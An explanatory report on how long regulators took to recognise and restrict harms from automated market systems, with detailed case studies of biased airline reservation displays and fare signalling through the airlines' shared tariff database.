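# How long regulators took to notice and act on the harms of automated market systems, from airline reservations to AI agents

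## What is being timed, and why regulators run late

Since the 1970s, companies have handed a growing share of market decisions to software. Airlines used computers to rank flights on travel agents' screens, and later exchanged fare information through a shared database. Programs took over much of the trading on stock exchanges. Websites began to auction each advertisement just before a page loads, and landlords, fuel stations and airlines adopted software that recommends or sets their prices.

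An automated optimizer is software that repeatedly ranks, prices, trades or bids in a market to advance its owner's goal. Some of these systems harmed people who had never chosen to use them, and public authorities restricted some of the harmful uses, often years after they began. These delays matter again because AI agents carry out multi-step tasks, including purchases and trades, with little human direction. If the earlier delays follow a pattern, that pattern may help forecast how long oversight of AI agents will take.

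### How software that works well can hurt people

An optimizer is software that chooses actions to raise a score, such as profit, bookings or auctions won. It tries an action, or calculates the action's effect on the score, and repeats whatever raises it. In a competitive market this often suits everyone, since the easiest way to sell more is to offer something better or cheaper. But the score includes only what the owner put into it. If the software can raise profit by imposing a loss on somebody else, the calculation doesn't subtract that loss. The software can therefore cause harm that nobody intended, and a more capable optimizer will find more chances to do so.

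Trading programs show how this could happen. Azzutti (2024) argues in *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading* that a program that learns by trial and error might settle on market manipulation, because manipulation can be the best strategy for the goal its owner set. In spoofing, for example, a program places large orders it does not intend to fill, waits for other traders to react to the apparent demand, then cancels the orders and trades at the better price. Rival programs might also learn to keep prices favourable to themselves without any agreement between their owners, which economists call tacit collusion. The evidence for tacit collusion by programs came mostly from theory and simulation, and Azzutti grants that clear evidence from real financial markets was still missing.

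In the strict sense, economists use "externality" to mean a cost that falls on someone outside the transaction. For example, factory smoke dirties a neighbour's washing, or a trading program sets off a crash that shrinks the savings of someone who did not trade that day. An overcharge caused by market power, meaning a seller's ability to hold prices above the competitive level, is not an externality in this sense, because it falls on the buyer, and someone else gains most of what she loses.

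Suppose a service costs 100 to provide and 1,000 people buy it at that price. Software then helps the sellers hold the price at 110, and 100 buyers drop out. The remaining 900 pay the sellers 9,000 more in total. The 100 who dropped out valued the service at between 100 and 110, so they lose about 5 each on average, or 500 in all. Only the 500 is a loss to society as a whole, because the 9,000 is a transfer from buyers to sellers.

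That is little comfort to the 900. They chose the service, not the software that priced it, and the sellers' score left out their loss just as a trading program's score leaves out the saver's. An authority's job is also much the same in both cases, since it has to notice the harm, prove it and get a restriction into force. So there is good reason for a history of regulatory delay to use "externality" broadly and count both. But competition authorities usually handle overcharges and financial regulators usually handle crashes, so some of the difference between two delays may be due to which agency was responsible.

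### The dates and the lags

This report uses three dates to time each case. Deployment is when a company first used the system commercially in the way that later caused harm. Recognition is when a public authority first put the harm on record, by opening an inquiry, publishing a finding or filing a complaint. The binding response is when a rule, court order or settlement restricting the harmful conduct first took effect. The recognition lag runs from deployment to recognition, the response lag runs from recognition to the binding response, and the total lag is the sum of the two.

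In an invented example, a haulage firm owns the screen that shippers use to find lorries, and in 1990 it starts to list its own lorries first. A competition authority opens an inquiry in 1998, and a rule against biased listing comes into force in 2004. The recognition lag is eight years, the response lag is six and the total lag is fourteen.

Economists have long timed government policy in a similar way. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972) quotes Milton Friedman, who distinguished three delays: from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to effect. Textbooks still teach a version of this. Lumen Learning's *Policy Implications of the Neoclassical Perspective*, for example, lists recognition, legislative and implementation lags. Friedman measures from when the need arises, but people can argue for decades about when that was, and deployment is easier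 to date. The total lag also leaves out the delay between action and effect, so victims may wait longer than that for relief.

The length of a lag also depends on what counts as a response. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a paper about robots that run on general AI models, says that public statements and preliminary consultations do not end a lag. That seems right, since a company can ignore both. Liu does count the opening of a formal regulatory or competition review as a response. The definition of a binding response excludes such reviews, because the haulage firm can keep listing its own lorries first while a review is under way.

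### Why the dates are hard to fix

Companies rarely switch a system on everywhere at once. If the haulage firm tried its biased list in one region in 1990 and went national in 1995, a critic could fairly say that the serious harm began in 1995 and that the authority took nine years, not fourteen. Counting from first use gives a definite date, but it makes regulators look slower than they were.

Harm can also build up where nobody is measuring. Liu gives the example of a warehouse where robots take over the carrying while people still pick and pack. Employment statistics record whether each worker has a job, and everyone still does, so the statistics don't show the change in pace, hours and tasks. Similarly, price statistics record what people paid, but not what they would have paid without the software.

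The people harmed may well notice first. If rival hauliers saw their bookings fall and complained to the authority in 1993, five years before it opened an inquiry, recognition would still date from 1998, because a complaint from a rival is not a finding by a public body. Moving recognition to 1993 would shorten the lag before it from eight years to three and lengthen the lag between recognition and action from six years to eleven, leaving the total at fourteen. An authority that is slow to act on complaints will therefore seem slow to notice the harm, so the total lag is more reliable than the split.

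The measured lag depends on which of a law's dates is used as the end point. The EU's main statute on securities markets, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), is dated 15 May 2014. It took effect on 3 January 2018, according to *Insights into UK investment firms’ efforts to comply with MiFID II*. A lag measured to the law's adoption is more than three and a half years shorter than one measured to the date firms had to comply.

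A rule in force may still not work. The haulage firm might obey the 2004 rule to the letter and still sell the top places on its screen to the highest bidder. Research on 200 years of corporate scandals, summarized on Oxford Law Blogs (2017), found that regulation tends to follow scandals and that new scandals tend to follow regulation. The researchers attribute the new scandals to firms moving their activities to unregulated areas, or to regulators relying on rules too narrow to catch the wrongdoing. The timing alone does not prove that explanation, but it is reason enough not to treat the date of a binding response as the date when the harm stopped.

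### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

The best-known explanation for why regulators act late is a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, a government could change its course easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

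In this dilemma, regulators are held back early on by a lack of knowledge and later mostly by politics. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article on environmental and safety regulation, explains that the benefits of an innovation tend to arrive quickly and go to particular people, while the harms tend to come late and spread over everyone. By the time anyone can demonstrate the harm, the technology has owners and customers who would lose from a change and will fight it. Our haulage firm's shippers have trained their staff on its screen, and even its rivals need the bookings.

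Both halves appear in the UK government's *Regulatory scrutiny of algorithmic trading systems*, written while governments were still drafting their rules. It reported that algorithmic trading had spread so quickly that there were essentially no evidence-based academic studies of how best to regulate it. Yet effective oversight under MiFID II was already going to cost several hundred million euros per country to set up, and a billion or more a year across the EU to run.

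*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not consider his dilemma a law of nature, though people often cite it as one. Genus and Stirling list his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies that tolerate error. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes the sharper objection that a new technology need not bring a new kind of harm. If a new factory process emits a pollutant that chemists have understood for a century, regulators know what to look for from the start. I think the same applies to markets, where biased advice and price-fixing are far older than computers. An authority may be unable to inspect the software, but that is a smaller gap in knowledge than the one Collingridge had in mind.

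The other common answer is the pacing problem, the idea that invention moves faster than rule-making. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects the case for it. Computing power and biological knowledge had grown exponentially, while Marchant's evidence indicated that legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower over the same decades. Laws also become outdated. For example, the US Congress tied clean-air requirements to an ozone standard and did not provide for changes to it, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically.

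Marchant's *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds that AI cuts across industries and agencies, that many of its risks fall under no existing regulator, and that governments fear holding back their own companies. Marchant predicted no comprehensive regulation of AI "for some time", except perhaps after a disaster. That prediction has held up fairly well. The EU adopted its AI Act five years later, in June 2024, and according to Liu, the Act's core requirements for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027 and August 2028.

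*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats the pacing problem as something that makes Collingridge's dilemma worse, but the two are different claims, though they overlap. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would still not know, in the early years, which law to pass, and perfect knowledge of the harm would not remove the need for years of drafting and negotiation. Ignorance mainly lengthens the recognition lag, while slow procedure mainly lengthens the response lag. The vested interests that Collingridge worried about also lengthen the response lag, so a long one does not by itself show that slow procedure was the cause.

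### Azzutti's timeline of EU trading rules

*The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology* (Azzutti, 2025) places EU trading rules and trading technology on a single timeline. The dates come from Azzutti's longer article. Programs that follow fixed if-then rules appeared in about 1980, programs that learn statistical patterns from data in about 2000, and deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, in about 2010. The EU introduced rules written for algorithmic trading only around 2012 to 2014, with MiFID II and a reform of the law on market abuse. The first MiFID, implemented in 2007, did not cover algorithmic trading (CFA Institute, 2012). Azzutti concludes that regulation has trailed trading technology throughout, and that the gap appears to have been widest in 2025, roughly a decade after the last major reform.

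The timeline's gap of more than thirty years is not a total lag in the sense defined above, because it compares inventions with laws and leaves out the date when anyone came to harm. Azzutti himself rightly calls the timeline "somewhat simplistic". He dates each technology by published research and warns that firms may have adopted the methods later. Also, not every new technique needs a new statute. MiFID II applies whatever technology a trading firm uses, and FinTech Scotland's *AI Governance after MiFID II*, which summarizes a later article on the subject, describes that neutrality as workable but says it doesn't address the risks specific to AI. Ten years without a reform could mean either that regulators neglected the problem or that the old rules mostly worked.

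### Sudden and gradual harm

Both accounts assume that new technology creates the need for new law. In *What Causes New Securities Regulation?*, the legal historian Stuart Banner doubted this for securities markets. Speculators took up fast stagecoaches, the telegraph and the telephone as soon as they could, he observes, and no burst of regulation followed any of them. Crashes brought new rules. Every English regulation of the eighteenth century came straight after a sustained fall in prices, New York's law of 1792 followed that year's crash, and the federal securities acts of the 1930s followed the crash of 1929. Banner's explanation is that suspicion of speculators is always there, but while prices rise, too many people who are making money oppose restrictions, and when prices fall, much of that opposition disappears.

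Banner presents this as a general trend with exceptions, and the EU's trading rules fit it only loosely. CFA Institute said in 2012 that the EU had escaped the worst of the recent trading mishaps but had the most far-reaching proposals. Perhaps legislatures can learn from crashes in other jurisdictions.

His history suggests that the form a harm takes may matter as much as the speed of the technology. Sudden harm, such as a market crash, happens in one public event. Gradual harm is spread thinly over many people and transactions and shows up only in data or internal documents, so no single event forces a minister to explain it. If software adds 50 cents to each of 20 million bookings a year, customers lose $10 million a year, but none of them loses enough to hire a lawyer or even write a letter.

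Recognition lag is measured from a system's deployment, not from the disaster, so it can be as long for sudden harm as for gradual harm. A trading program can run for ten years without incident, help cause a crash, and face an official inquiry within the week. Its recognition lag is ten years, though no authority overlooked an injury in that time. A 50-cent overcharge that stays hidden for ten years has the same lag, but by then customers have lost 100 million.

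## Airline reservation screens that favoured their owners, 1976 to 2004

### How Sabre and Apollo reached travel agents

American Airlines built Sabre, its computerized reservation system, with IBM and launched it in 1960 to track seats on its own flights. Anyone who wanted a seat still had to contact American's staff. Edelman's *Distribution at American Airlines (A)* (2009) reports that American's marketing department began putting Sabre terminals in travel agencies in 1976, and that 130 locations had them within a year. United Airlines offered agents its own system, Apollo, and TWA, Eastern and Delta followed. Airlines made their first offers to agents in 1976 and 1977, according to *Computer Reservation Systems* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress.

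In the mid-1970s, a committee of airlines was discussing a single shared reservation system. According to *Estimating the Effects of Display Bias in Computer Reservation Systems* (1990), the effort collapsed when United and American, the two largest domestic airlines, pulled out to build their own. Each system still had to list other airlines' flights, because no airline flew everywhere and travel agents had little use for a screen that showed only one airline. The fares came from a database that the airlines shared.

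Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, letting them choose their own routes and fares. The number of fares soared, and passengers turned to travel agents to make sense of them. Agents sold 38% of domestic tickets by value in 1977 and 60 to 65% in 1982, according to the Department of Justice (2003). Most agencies used only one reservation system, since a second meant more training and a second set of accounts. An airline that wanted to reach the agencies using Sabre therefore had to be in Sabre, on whatever terms its owner, American, set.

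### How a ranking formula can hide a flight

A screen in the early 1980s had room for about eight flights, so the software had to rank the available flights. *Competition in the Airline Computerized Reservation System Industry* (Rezendes 1988), GAO testimony to Congress, describes the usual order. Nonstop flights ranked above flights with a stop, direct flights above connections, and flights close to the passenger's preferred departure time above the rest.

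An owner could tilt this order by adding a penalty to its rivals' flights. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit gave a hypothetical example in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), its ruling on the rules that followed. A customer wants to leave Denver for New York at about noon. Frontier has a flight at noon and United has one at 12:25. With a 30-minute penalty, United's Apollo system ranks Frontier's flight as if it left at 12:30, so United's flight comes first.

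On a busier route, the same penalty can push a rival off the first screen. Suppose a customer asks for a noon flight, and the software scores each flight by its distance from noon in minutes, lowest first. The owner has eight flights, leaving every five minutes from 12:05 to 12:40, and a rival has two, at 12:12 and 12:18. The rival's flights score 12 and 18, which puts them third and fifth. A 30-minute penalty raises their scores to 42 and 48. The owner's flights all score 40 or less, so they fill the first screen and the rival's two start the second.

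The true departure times still appeared, and a travel agent could reach the second screen by pressing a button. But a 1981 Sabre study found that more than half of its sales came from the first line and almost 92% from the first screen. This was partly because the top flight was often the best one for the customer. The Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) acknowledges this, but adds that airlines had long known that a higher position brought extra bookings by itself.

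Owners could also load their own fare cuts into the computer first and their own fare increases last, and in extreme cases they deleted rivals' sale fares. The Department of Justice explains that most of a flight's cost stays the same whether or not a few more passengers board, so losing only a few could make a route no longer worth flying for a rival. The owner then faced less competition on that route and could raise its fares, which even passengers who had never dealt with a biased screen would pay.

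### From complaints to rules

By 1982 Congress had received so many complaints from travel agents and from airlines without their own reservation systems that it asked for an investigation. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division both began inquiries that year. The Justice Department concluded that owners used their systems to weaken competition, but it did not sue. The Board invited comments on possible rules in September 1983, formally proposed rules in March 1984 and issued them on 27 July. They took effect that November.

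The recognition lag was about six years and the response lag about two, or eight in total. The starting date is the least certain, because it is easier to establish when the terminals arrived than when the bias began. United's later estimate of its extra profits from Apollo, reported in GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986), starts in 1978. If serious bias began only then, the recognition lag was four years and the total lag six.

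United resisted throughout. Gesell records in *United Airlines, Inc. v. McKinnon* that the airline sued to stop the Board from enforcing an order for a special report on almost every aspect of Apollo. United then asked the Seventh Circuit to strike down the rules, arguing that the Board could punish unfair practices case by case but not ban them by general rule. The court upheld the rules in 1985.

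The Board moved from inquiry to binding rules in two years, which is fairly quick, but it had two advantages. A statute already prohibited unfair and deceptive practices in the sale of air travel, so Congress did not have to pass a new one. Also, although the harm to passengers was gradual, a rival airline that lost millions of dollars had a strong incentive to hire lawyers and lobby Congress.

The rules barred airline-owned systems from using an airline's identity to rank or select flights, with an exception for certain foreign airlines. They also prohibited owners from charging airlines different fees, and limited their contracts with travel agents to five years. Anyone could ask for the ranking criteria and the weight of each. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) cites this provision as an early example of algorithmic transparency.

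### The owners' defence

Robert Crandall, American's president, told Congress that the preferential display of the airline's flights, and the market share it brought, was "the competitive raison d'etre" for creating Sabre. Sandvig and colleagues call this "Crandall's complaint" and paraphrase it as asking why anyone would build an expensive algorithm if they couldn't bias it in their own favour.

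American and United had taken a risk on their reservation systems, and travel agents plainly wanted them. American reported that its first 200 agency installations brought in $20.1 million a year in extra passenger revenue, a return of 500%. An airline that had expected no such advantage might have spent its money on aircraft instead. In 1985 American and United told the Senate that their returns matched those on similarly risky investments. United put the return on its system, Apollo, at 5% a year, and American put the return on Sabre at just under 19%.

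Those figures left out the extra ticket sales, which by Crandall's account were the whole point of the system. GAO thought the calculation should include them. A later study by the Transportation Department, which had taken over from the Board, included them and estimated that both systems returned more than 50% a year through 1986.

Rezendes also doubted that the profits were a reward for enterprise. In the mid-1970s only United and American had the national networks and the revenue to build such a system alone, and they owed those networks to routes that the Board had awarded them under regulation. The two airlines had also abandoned the plan for a shared system. That system may never have been built even with their support, because earlier proposals had failed over disagreements between airlines and doubts about antitrust law. Travel agents and the systems' owners also said that competition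 between the systems had improved them.

Even if the investment deserved a high return, bias was a poor way to pay for it. Unlike a fee, which charges airlines for a service they use, bias takes money from passengers who end up on worse flights and from rivals whose better flights go unseen. It earns the owner the most when its flight would not have been chosen on merit.

### What the owners still earned after 1984

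If biased screens had produced all the extra revenue, it should have vanished when the rules against bias took effect in November 1984. United claimed that it had, while a consulting firm hired by eleven competing airlines assumed that half of it remained. GAO found in 1986 that both sides were guessing, because each had adjusted figures from before the rules, and recommended that the Transportation Department do a proper study.

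The Department's study, which Rezendes summarized for Congress in 1988, contradicted United. According to the owners' own analyses, having a system raised their airline revenue by 9 to 24% before the rules and by 9 to 15% afterwards, a drop of about a quarter in the midpoint. The Department calculated a higher range for the period after the rules, 12 to 40%.

The Department attributed the remaining advantage to a "halo effect", in which travel agents favoured the airline that supplied their system because they had a working relationship with it. Booking with that airline also had practical benefits, because its system often had the most reliable information about its last few seats and could print boarding passes for its flights. A ban on biased screens could not remove these advantages, because they did not depend on how the screen displayed flights.

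The Department of Justice used the same 9 to 15% in its 2003 comments, but as a share of the tickets sold through the systems. It valued that share at $900 million to $1.5 billion for 1988, which implies total ticket sales of about $10 billion. The department attributed that share to bias, which is hard to reconcile with the halo explanation. Yet it also judged that the rules against biased displays had worked, while those meant to end the systems' power over airlines had failed. Both judgements are consistent with the figures if most of the remaining advantage came from the agents' loyalty and the owners' better data.

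Before the ban on unequal fees, the systems' owners charged each airline whatever it would pay, and generally charged close competitors more. After the ban, United and American each set a single fee for all airlines. This raised some airlines' fees by as much as 264% on Apollo and 600% on Sabre, and lowered others. Republic Airlines challenged the ban in court, complaining that it had raised Republic's costs.

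By 1986 the most common fee was $1.85 for each flight segment, so a passenger who changed planes once cost the airline $3.70. The Transportation Department found that the two large systems charged about double what a booking cost them, even after allowing for a reasonable profit. Airlines had little choice but to pay. In 1984 Continental refused to pay PARS, a smaller system owned by TWA, and lost so much revenue that it gave in after six weeks. Southwest managed without paying full fees, but Rezendes thought only an airline with its reputation and unusual low-cost routes could do so.

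GAO estimated how much each system took from other airlines in 1986 by adding the excess fees to the net gain from extra ticket sales. Sabre received about $343 million, Apollo about $303 million, PARS about $57 million and Delta's DATAS II about $46 million. Most of this was a transfer between companies, but the fees also raised the cost of flying. GAO warned that the payments could drive airlines without systems out of some markets. Rezendes told Congress that the Department should act, and set out options including making airlines sell their systems and abolishing booking fees. The Department revised its rules four years later, but fees continued to rise.

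### Bias that never mentions an airline

The 1984 rules prohibited ranking flights by airline but allowed every other criterion. They also covered only a system's principal display, so some owners added secondary displays and biased those. The Department of Transportation first persuaded these owners to stop and then banned the practice in 1992.

Other disputes concerned the data behind the ranking. In June 1986 Delta complained to the Department about elapsed time, the time between a flight's departure and arrival. Sabre ranked shorter trips higher. The Los Angeles Times' *Delta Claims Bias in American's Booking System* reports Delta's allegation that American kept two timetables, a realistic one for its own use and one with faster times for Sabre. American denied this. Delta calculated that rivals would lose $120 million a year in a hypothetical case where each of some 50,000 Sabre terminals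 diverted one $200 round trip a month. The maximum penalty was $1,000 for each violation.

Two years later Texas Air, the parent of Continental and Eastern, accused American and United of giving travel agents unreliable information about competitors' flights and seats, as the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. These allegations were harder to judge than a 30-minute penalty, because a fair ranking formula could still produce a biased list if the data were wrong.

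When the Department reviewed the rules in 1991 and 1992, American asked it to make other systems rely less on elapsed time. The Department noticed a motive in American's internal documents, which showed that ranking by elapsed time tended to put American's flights lower. It declined to prescribe a formula because it doubted that there was one best way to list flights and expected competition for travel agents' business to keep the displays reasonable.

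Apollo's ranking formula gave heavy weight to how close a flight's departure was to the time the customer requested, and little weight to how long the trip took. Suppose a customer asks to leave at noon. A connection leaves at noon and arrives at 6:30, while a one-stop flight with no change of plane leaves at 1:00 and arrives at 5:00. Ranked by departure time alone, the connection comes first, although it arrives an hour and a half later.

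The formula did not include any airline's name, but it helped United and US Airways, Apollo's main American owners, because they ran large hubs with many connections. Alaska Airlines, which had no such network, estimated it could lose $15 million a year. The travel agents' trade association complained that its members might have to search five screens to find a good one-stop flight. The Department questioned the display's fairness in August 1994, but Galileo, which operated Apollo, left it in place. Three and a half years later, in February 1998, a rule took effect that required systems either to give significant weight to elapsed time or to rank single-plane flights above connections.

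A second rule in the same package required every system to offer at least one display that did not favour connections on a single airline. Passengers usually prefer these connections because the airline coordinates the two flights. But Apollo also treated a connection between United and a partner flying under United's code as a single-airline connection. At Denver, it therefore listed the partner's propeller aircraft above Frontier's jets whenever a passenger was changing to a United flight.

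The Department had also proposed requiring every ranking formula to bear a rational relation to what passengers want, but it postponed the idea to a later review and never adopted it. Its rules therefore banned only the tricks it had already seen, and owners could look for others.

### Repeal and the internet

The 1992 rules were originally due to expire at the end of 1997, so that the Department of Transportation would have to reconsider them. The Department extended the date several times. In November 2002 its *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations; Statements of General Policy* (2002) still proposed to keep many of the rules, including the ban on biased displays. Fourteen months later its *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) abandoned them. Most of the rules lapsed on 31 January 2004, and the ban on biased displays lapsed on 31 July.

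The Transportation Department's main reason was that US airlines had sold their reservation systems. Sabre became independent of American Airlines in March 2000, Galileo went to the travel company Cendant in October 2001, and three airlines sold Worldspan, the last system in US airline hands, in 2003. An independent owner has no airline of its own to favour, but it can favour airlines that pay, and the Department of Justice warned that the systems' owners apparently already planned to do this. It advised keeping the ban on bias, which had stopped real abuses at little cost. The Transportation Department kept the ban for six months and called its decision consistent with the Department of Justice's advice. That overstated how closely it had followed the advice.

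The other reason was the internet. American and United had argued in the 1990s that passengers could now find flights for themselves, and the Department had answered that few did. The argument was stronger by 2002. Traditional travel agents' share of sales at the five large airlines that owned the booking site Orbitz had fallen from 76% in May 2000 to 67% in March 2002. Airlines could also now press a reservation system to lower its fees by keeping their cheapest fares on their own websites until it did.

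The argument was sound for holidaymakers with simple trips, who could check several websites in a few minutes and would suffer little harm from a biased list on one of them. But less than 10% of corporate travel was booked online, and many companies forbade their employees to book that way even when the fare was lower. Online agencies such as Travelocity and Expedia also relied on the same reservation systems. Websites could be biased as well. Delta had an agreement with Priceline, an online ticket seller, that kept other airlines from offering seats there on routes to and from Atlanta.

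The Department of Transportation accepted that reservation systems still had power over most airlines and might well bias their displays if the ban ended at once. It expected that power to keep shrinking, and promised to act against any abuse under the general law. From August 2004 a system's owner could sell the top line of the screen, and a regulator who objected would have to prove that the particular arrangement was unfair or deceptive.

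## The airlines' shared fare database, 1988 to 2004

Reservation systems got their fares from a database that the airlines jointly owned. In 1992 the US Department of Justice accused eight airlines of using that database to negotiate fares with each other. The software each airline used to sell its own seats shows most clearly what the airlines stood to gain.

### How an airline decides which seats to sell cheaply

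Airlines sell some seats cheaply to people who book early and hold others for business travellers, who tend to book late and pay more. They use yield management software to decide how many seats to sell at each fare. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992) said that airlines adjusted these numbers continuously in response to projected and actual demand.

The simplest version of the calculation, Littlewood's rule, covers a flight with two fares on which the discount passengers book first. The airline holds a seat back from them as long as:

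full fare × chance of selling that seat at the full fare > discount fare

Suppose a plane has 100 seats, the discount fare is $100 and the full fare is $240. The airline expects between 11 and 30 full-fare passengers, each number equally likely. If it holds back 22 seats for them, the last of those seats sells only when at least 22 full-fare passengers turn up. That happens in 9 cases out of 20, so the seat earns an average of $108, more than the guaranteed $100 from selling it at the discount. A 23rd seat would sell in only 8 cases out of 20 and earn an average of $96. The airline therefore holds back 22 seats and offers the other 78 at the discount.

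The rule treats both fares as fixed. If every airline on the route raised its discount fare to $105, the split would stay the same, and this flight would earn $390 more whenever its discount seats sold out. But an airline that raised the fare alone would lose passengers to its rivals, so it would want to know beforehand whether they would follow.

### What the airlines filed

The Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATPCO) collected fares from nearly every domestic airline and sent them to the reservation systems and other airlines. Its owners included the eight airlines that the Justice Department later sued. Each sent ATPCO its fare changes at least once every weekday, and ATPCO distributed all the airlines' changes just as often. An entry gave the fare type, the price and the restrictions, such as how far ahead a passenger had to book, but not the number of seats on sale at that price.

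An airline could also attach up to two footnotes to a fare. A footnote might contain a first ticket date, when the fare was supposed to go on sale, or a last ticket date, when sales were supposed to end. Neither date was binding, because the airline could change it or withdraw the fare at any time. Each footnote had a short code, such as "A" or "32", and an airline could put the same code on fares for many routes.

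The airlines ran programs that sorted all these filings into detailed daily reports, or paid contractors to do it. The reports showed which of a rival's changes on different routes belonged together. Travel agents had no such tools, and their reservation screens showed one route at a time, usually for a particular day, without the footnote codes. The airlines could therefore exchange messages through a database that served the public, and hardly anyone else could read them.

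### Raising a fare without losing a sale

According to the Justice Department, the airlines used the footnotes to bargain over fare increases. An invented example shows how this could work.

Airlines A, B and C all sell a $200 holiday fare on the same 20 routes. On 1 March, A files a $220 fare for all 20, with a first ticket date of 15 March and the footnote code 32. It also files a last ticket date of 14 March for its $200 fares. B's program groups A's new fares by their shared code, so B's staff can see that A wants to raise all 20 fares together. B would rather keep fares low on five of the routes, so it files $220 on only the other 15, while C files nothing.

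A postpones its increase to 22 March. It also files a very low fare on a route from C's main hub, again with the code 32, to show C why. C gives in and files $220 on all 20 routes for 22 March, and A removes the low fare. B adds the five routes it had left out, perhaps because A has accepted an increase that B wants elsewhere. On 22 March all three airlines start charging $220.

Nobody could buy a $220 ticket before that day, so A lost no passengers by proposing the fare. If A had instead raised its fare on 1 March, it would have lost sales to B and C until they matched the increase.

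Real negotiations could last for weeks and cover thousands of routes. A Continental employee wrote that an increase could be "delayed again and again until we have the full cooperation" of the other airlines. The Department of Justice said in *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al., Proposed Final Judgment* (1994) that it had identified more than fifty agreements that raised fares on hundreds of routes. These included major routes, such as New York to Chicago, and minor ones, such as Klamath Falls, Oregon, to Tampa, Florida.

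### Trading one discount for another

The department also described a second kind of bargain, in which airlines used last ticket dates to get rid of discounts. In its main example, from April 1989, American offered discount fares on a few flights a day between Dallas and Chicago, both of which were its hubs. Delta had plenty of empty seats on the route, so it offered the same discount on all its flights.

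American responded with several filings at once. It matched Delta by extending the discount to all its own Dallas to Chicago flights, but with a last ticket date only a few days away. It filed another version of the discount for just two flights, with a first ticket date in the future. It also filed fares between Dallas and Atlanta, both Delta hubs, with the same prices, footnote code and last ticket date as its new Dallas to Chicago fares. The department interpreted these filings as an offer to end American's discount in Delta's market if Delta restricted its discount in American's market.

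A Delta employee who saw the matching prices and footnotes called American's Atlanta fares an "obvious retaliation". Delta replaced its discount with one for only two specific flights. American then removed its Atlanta fares before the last ticket date it had advertised. For many travellers, the price of a round trip between Dallas and Chicago rose by as much as $138.

The footnote code mattered because a price cut is easy to misread. If American had cut its Atlanta fares without the code, Delta might have thought American wanted more passengers there and cut its own fares in reply. Other airlines might have done the same. By using the code to link the two routes, American could punish Delta for one discount without starting a price war.

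### The investigation and the judgments

The Department of Justice alleged that the airlines' conduct had begun by April 1988 at the latest. The department announced its complaint on 21 December 1992 and said that it followed a three-year investigation (*Justice Department Files Price Fixing Suit Against Eight Airlines*, 1992), which must therefore have begun around the end of 1989. A federal court docketed a class action by passengers against the airlines in 1990.

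United and USAir agreed to settle on the day the department sued. Their settlement needed a federal judge to find it in the public interest, and most of the more than 700 comments submitted opposed it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *US v. Airline Tariff Pub. Co* (1993), approved it on 1 November 1993, noting that a settlement did not have to be the best possible one to pass the test. The other six airlines and ATPCO settled in March 1994, and the court entered the judgment against them on 10 August.

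On these dates, the recognition lag was a little under two years and the response lag about four, for a total of about five and a half. That is quicker than the response to biased reservation screens, but the starting date favors the department. The Department of Justice explained in *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al.; Public Comments* (1994) that the practice grew out of the years of regulation, when airlines had to file fare changes in advance so that officials could review them. If the airlines began to bargain this way soon after Congress deregulated them in 1978, the total lag was closer to fifteen years.

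The same history helped keep the case out of criminal court. An airline could say that it had always filed its fares early, and the department thought this would make criminal intent much harder to prove beyond a reasonable doubt. In a civil case, the department had to show only that a violation was more likely than not. A civil injunction could also stop the practice, which was the department's main goal.

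### The airlines' defence

American "vigorously denied" the allegations. It said that its pricing was legal and that it settled to avoid the burden and expense of a trial. None of the airlines admitted anything, and no court ruled on whether they had fixed prices.

The airlines argued that ticket dates helped customers, who could buy before a fare went up. Michael London, a traveller from Texas who also owned shares in one of the airlines, agreed. He wrote to the department that his travel agent used to look for lower fares due to go on sale later, and that he planned trips around them.

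This may well have worked for him sometimes, but by the Department of Justice's count, the dates were wrong 54% of the time. In 28% of cases the fare was still available fifteen days or more after its last ticket date, and in 13% the airline withdrew it early. An airline that wanted to warn its customers could also have advertised the change, which the settlement still allowed in general terms.

A better defence was that airlines have to publish their fares to sell tickets, and that antitrust law lets a company watch and copy a rival's prices. Baker (1996), an economist who had worked on the government's side, takes this defence seriously in the speech *The 1996 Antitrust Conference*. If copying alone were illegal, a court would have no practical remedy except to set the prices itself. The law therefore prohibits companies from negotiating prices and giving each other assurances, but allows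 high prices reached in other ways.

Baker thought the airlines had plainly gone through that process. A company that merely follows a leader might raise all its fares by the same percentage, but these airlines linked routes that had nothing in common except a footnote code, and they revised the package over several rounds before anyone could buy a ticket. The Dallas to Chicago episode supports him, since Delta's employee understood American's filing as a reply to Delta's. But the government picked that example, and a trial might have turned up innocent explanations for some of the fifty agreements.

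### Did the computers do anything wrong?

One could also object that this case does not belong in a history of automated optimizers. People read the reports and decided which fares to file. The shared database did not optimize anything, and yield management only allocated seats once the fares were known. On this view, the airlines engaged in ordinary price fixing and used a computer only to pass the messages.

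In its report on the 1994 settlement, the Deseret News quoted Assistant Attorney General Anne Bingaman comparing the airlines' fare filings to conversations that conspirators used to hold by telephone or in hotel rooms. She said the method was new but the conduct was ordinary price fixing.

The objection is right about who did the bargaining, but the sorting programs did more than carry messages. With thousands of routes and new filings every weekday, staff would have struggled without them to spot a proposal spread over hundreds of fares, let alone check whether every rival had matched it. Negotiating like this by telephone would probably have been impossible. So the case shows software making a familiar harm practical on a much larger scale.

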